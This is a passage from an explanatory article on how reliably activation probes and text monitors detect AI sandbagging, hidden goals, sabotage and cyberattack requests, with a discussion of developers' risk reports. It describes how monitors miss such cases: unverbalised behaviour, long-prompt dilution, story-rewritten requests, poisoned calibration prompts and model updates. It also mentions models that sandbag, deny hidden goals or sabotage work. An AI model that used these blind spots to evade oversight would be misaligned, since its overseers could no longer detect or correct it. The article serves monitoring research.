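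On AgentDojo, raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10% increased the primary probe's detections from two cases to 20, but the probe also flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt. Gao calculates that so many false alarms would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. They evidently didn't, so the promised limit did not hold. Both detections at the 5% limit came from the Slack environment, one of four in the benchmark, so an average detection rate would be a poor guide to what the absence of an alarm means in the other three.

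Choosing probes by AUROC can favour the less sensitive one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Behaviour that leaves no trace in the text

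A probe may detect a behaviour from words that mention it, such as a system prompt telling the model to sandbag or written reasoning in which the model plans to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out these words before scoring the probe lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, depending on the setting.

The researchers also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. If the monitor's scores with and without the behaviour followed bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate would fall from 23% to 9% for bias and from 54% to 5% for sandbagging, which is no better than chance.

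Flaws in the probes may not fully explain the misses. A model trained to give bad answers might do so without representing that it is holding back, so a probe for deliberate sandbagging would have nothing to detect. But a miss will still mislead an operator who wants to know whether test scores understate the model's ability, whatever the cause.

Larger probes trained on more varied data can do better, like those that distinguished between two models' identical denials of a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on models developed in China, using 90 politically sensitive questions that these models are known to answer falsely. On every model except the smallest, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. This test is easier than it may seem, because false and truthful answers to political questions are worded differently, and the researchers kept only the clearest examples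 of each.

### Long and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on several other kinds of input, including long prompts that placed a request before, after or among code repositories. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text.

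| Attack | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaged linear probe scores every token and takes the mean, so a long harmless text dilutes the signal from a harmful request. Suppose each token of the request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. A 100-token request among 100 other tokens has a mean of +2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request's tokens still score +5 each, but the mean is −0.999, almost exactly what the prompt would score without the request.

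Taking the maximum instead of the mean avoids the dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe, which takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over windows, flagged 1.2% of them. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of attacks, but took 22 times the resources to train.

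The selected probe's sensitivity still varies widely with the kind of attack. When the probe doesn't flag an input, the odds of an attack on a long prompt fall by a factor of about 33, but the odds of a request rewritten as a story fall by a factor of only about 2.3. An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can't tell which figure applies.

Some of these misses result from a deliberate tradeoff. When choosing the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and users dislike having harmless requests blocked. This is reasonable for a widely used product. It makes alarms more trustworthy, but it also makes the absence of an alarm somewhat weaker evidence that a prompt contains no attack.

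### Model updates under a frozen probe

Even a carefully measured detection rate can become outdated when the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes for harmful prompts across 16 public model updates without changing the probes or their thresholds. They had originally set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

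The AUROC can stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score equally, the order doesn't change, but more scores cross the threshold. The following figures are for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.98, whose scores form bell curves of equal width, after an update shifts all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations.

| Shift in all scores | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of silence |
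|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 72% | 0.28 |
| Upwards | 15% | 97% | 0.04 |
| Downwards | 0.01% | 24% | 0.76 |

An upward shift, the more common direction in these comparisons, causes many false alarms but makes the lack of an alarm stronger evidence of absence. A downward shift is more dangerous for anyone relying on the lack of an alarm, partly because fewer alarms look like good news, which makes the shift harder to notice.

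A rule based on rechecking the AUROC after an update flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A rule that estimated the new false-alarm rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of these cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. Shire and Kim could also restore the intended false-alarm rate without new labels by setting a new threshold on the stored prompts. Measuring the new detection rate, however, requires labelled harmful prompts.

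The stored prompts must also be trustworthy. With a 1% limit and 1,000 prompts, the ten or so highest scores set the threshold, so a few harmful prompts among them can raise it far too high. When Shire and Kim made high-scoring harmful prompts 1% of the stored set, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor miss its target.

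### Where probes outperform text monitors

The usual alternative to an activation monitor is a second language model that reads the text, but this can also miss a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on agents doing an ordinary task, which in some runs were also told to pursue a hidden side task. They trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model knowingly says something false. To score each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", as in their tests on hidden goals. The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its private reasoning or system prompt.

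On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor 0.977. On BashArena, a set of command-line tasks, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. These small differences in AUROC understate the advantage of probes, just as AUROC did not show the failure on AgentDojo. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected more than the text monitors for all three of the largest agents. The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-397B, where a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

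Some features of the comparison favour the probes. The agent had read instructions to pursue the side task, so its activations may reflect text that the other monitors never saw. A model that sabotages work on its own initiative has no such instructions. However, the researchers counted steps before the sabotage began as negatives, so a probe that only detected the instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps. They also set each detector's threshold on the test data, at the score that 1% of negative steps exceed. This treats all the detectors alike, but an operator has to fix the threshold in advance, and Gao's results show how much can go wrong between calibration and use. Some monitors did badly because their commercial providers blocked many of the requests, so stronger text monitors may exist.

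Gao's results on two benchmarks support the same conclusion. At the 5% limit, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes prompts from 37.8% to 64.2%, and of refusals from 61.3% to 71.9%. On AgentDojo, adding activations produced no detectable improvement.

The clearest advantage of probes is that they need little extra compute. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so only the small classifier is extra, whereas a text monitor has to run a second model over all the text. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model monitor, with similar overall accuracy. A probe that needs an appended question uses somewhat more compute, because the monitored model has to process the question.

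Probes that need little compute also work well in combination with a language model. In one arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Flash can correct the probe only when the probe's score is in the middle range, so the combination still misses attacks to which the probe gives a confidently low score.

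### Why alarms and silences deserve different trust

A strict limit on false alarms makes a monitor's alarms much more informative than its silences. An alarm multiplies the odds that the target is present by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. In Gao's test on high-stakes prompts at the 5% limit, these were 0.642 and 0.0066, so an alarm raises the odds about 97-fold, while silence lowers them by a factor of only about 2.8. Starting from 10%, the probability rises to 92% after an alarm and falls to 3.8% after silence. (The factor of 97 is imprecise, since it depends on about two false alarms in 300 harmless cases.)

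When the target is rare, most alarms are false, even from a good monitor. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the target, the same alarm raises the probability only to about 1%. Without an alarm, the probability is below one in 10,000, but almost entirely because the target is rare. If an operator reports that nearly all conversations without an alarm are harmless, that figure mostly reflects the target's rarity.

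Developers may also want to draw a conclusion from many silent conversations at once. If a monitor with sensitivity s reads N independent conversations, and none contains a confirmed case, the 95% upper bound on the share that contain the target is about

3 / (N × s)

For a million conversations, the bound is six per million if the monitor's sensitivity is 50% and about 39 per million if it is 7.6%. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, there is no bound. As with repeated readings of a single task, the bound does not hold if the monitor cannot detect one kind of case.

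### Silence as evidence in risk reports

Developers make a similar inference when they argue that a model is safe partly because they looked for misalignment and found little. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, unknown misalignment present across contexts is very unlikely. One of the four supporting claims appeals to the company's alignment assessment, which is evidence against unknown misalignment only to the extent that it would have found it. None of the report's eight main claims is specifically about readings of a model's internals, so a probe that detects nothing could at most be one part of the case. The February edition (2026) also used the alignment assessment as a main claim in its argument about sabotage.

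Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This matters for sensitivity because a model that is bad at hiding would probably have been detected. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview similarly examines how well the model can keep secrets and reason opaquely. The August report acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of being tested more common, than Anthropic believes, and either would make an assessment that finds no problems weaker evidence. A probe that detects no test awareness would not rule it out, since Donnelly and colleagues' model recognised tests while two probes for that recognition scored at chance.

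METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

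Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their objection is about the sensitivity of the whole body of evidence, including behavioural tests. Suppose the methods give a verdict of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who gave high risk a probability of 20% beforehand should still give it about 14% after reading that verdict. To justify a larger change, Anthropic would have to show that its methods usually detect high risk in models known to be dangerous.
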